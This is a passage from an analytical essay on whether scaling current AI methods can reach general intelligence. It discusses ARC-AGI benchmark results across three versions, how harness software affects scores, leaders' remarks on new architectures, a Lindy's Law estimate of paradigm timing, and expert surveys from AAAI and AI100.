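Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would come naturally once large models kept training during use. In a 2025 note, he wrote that scaling research still strongly supported this prediction but that nobody was using continual learning in practice. Training on new material can damage older skills, and a model that changes after release is no longer the one the developer tested for dangerous abilities. But the attention mechanism doesn't prevent developers from updating a transformer every night, so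 the solution may be a new training method rather than a new architecture.

### ARC-AGI as a test

In 2019, François Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI, in response to his own objection that benchmarks reward practised skill. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. Each task has a different rule, so memorising old answers should help little.

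Models that relied on pretraining alone did poorly on the ARC-AGI test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Even GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, reached only about 10%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. Using 172 times as much compute per task added about 12 points, bringing its score to 87.5%. The big jump therefore came with reasoning training and inference compute. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, noted that o3 had trained on some of the test's public tasks.

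Chollet and his colleagues made a harder set of grids in 2025, then changed the format in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the goal by trying things out, and then reach it. The new format made a large difference to the performance of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026.

| Version | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
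| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a rule from a few grids | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Exploring games without instructions | 0.4% |

If the grid tasks had measured a general ability to handle anything new, a model that had nearly mastered them should have done much better at the games. But the scoring exaggerates the drop. At launch, ARC Prize divided the human baseline number of actions by the number the system needed and squared the result, so a system that finished a level in ten times as many actions as the baseline earned only 1%.

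Later models scored higher. ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30.2% for that model. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

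Both results used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it. This supports critics who say the model alone had not mastered the games. But even with the standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the fair way to compare models, Astra scored more than 100 times as high as the best model in March. OpenAI has not published Astra's compute or training tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a larger model, more RL or practice on similar games.

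The 99.9% is still relevant to whether people will get a capable system, because they use models together with such software, but it is less relevant to whether scale alone produced one. A person also has their own way of remembering a long game, which no one has to design for them.

Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Researchers needed about five years to get high scores on the first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark, about one year on the second, and under six months on the third. That pace is strong evidence that current methods can learn such tasks. Yet each new version was hard for the best models when it appeared, which is what Chollet would expect if developers were mastering one kind of novelty at a time. First scores on an unfamiliar format, before companies have had time to prepare for it,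 are therefore better evidence of general ability than later records. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### If a new architecture is needed

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that there was about a 50–50 chance that scaling existing methods would be enough without new ones. That December, he said at an Axios event that developers must push scaling to the maximum, because it would be at least a key part of an AGI system and could be all of it. He also said he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Marcus lists him among those no longer "on board" with pure scaling, which fits his suspicion about breakthroughs better than his 50–50 estimate.

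Marcus's headline about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also goes further than the remarks he quotes. In March 2026, Altman said he would bet that researchers can still find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs", and that he would look for one with AI's help. Altman is predicting that a much better architecture exists, but he doesn't say in the quoted remarks that AGI depends on it. Such an architecture would certainly be valuable. By Gundlach and colleagues' very uncertain estimate, moving from LSTMs to transformers was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 350 at 2023 scale. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain of that size equals more than four years of growth.

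Suppose the critics are right and AGI does need a new paradigm. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that it could still come soon. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. A common version is:

P(no successor within t more years) = T/(T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within the next nine years, and a 25% chance within a third of that time, or three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within a little over five years. Many people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years.

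The rule is crude. Alexander's own list of advances has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, so someone applying the rule in 2009 would have put the chance of a large advance the next year at about 2%. The calculation also estimates when any large advance will arrive, and that advance may not supply what is missing. If only half of such advances would supply it, the chance of getting one that does within three years falls from 25% to about 12%, and the chance of AGI is lower still if it needs two of them.

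Alexander expects easy discoveries to run out, but he thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI systems, will make up for that. He also expects a new paradigm to spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the data centres now exist. This assumes that the new method runs well on chips chosen for transformers.

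Alexander's last argument is that companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with more compute. He thinks that if this stops, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have and then continue from where they left off. A few months seems optimistic. Small tests of new methods often mislead, so companies might need many large experiments to find out which proposals work. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. If he is right, there may be few well-developed proposals to try. But Alexander's main conclusion still holds, because even someone who is sure that transformers will fall short has no good grounds for being sure that AGI is decades away.

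### What researchers expect

In the most quoted survey on this question, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. The survey appears in the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a March 2025 report from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society.

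The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics and just over half from North America. People chose whether to take part, so the error could be larger than the margin of about four percentage points for a random sample of that size. Academics know the field well, though most don't work on the largest models and can't see companies' unpublished results. The wording is also ambiguous, since a respondent might count RL on a transformer as either a current approach or a new one. Respondents could also expect AGI within ten years while agreeing with the majority that scaling alone won't produce it. They answered before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and all of it on ARC-AGI-3.

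A newer assessment comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the 12 main conclusions of the panel's November 2026 report. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but says that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, and that these limits are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute.

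Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the 12 panellists expect the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Giving models more time to reason is still scaling in the broad sense, so the headline fits pretraining better than compute in general. Sara Hooker sat on the panel and makes a similar case in her essay on the decline of scaling, so the report and the essay are not fully independent evidence.

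The panel does not decide in any of its 12 conclusions whether scaling can produce general intelligence. It says that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. It also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.
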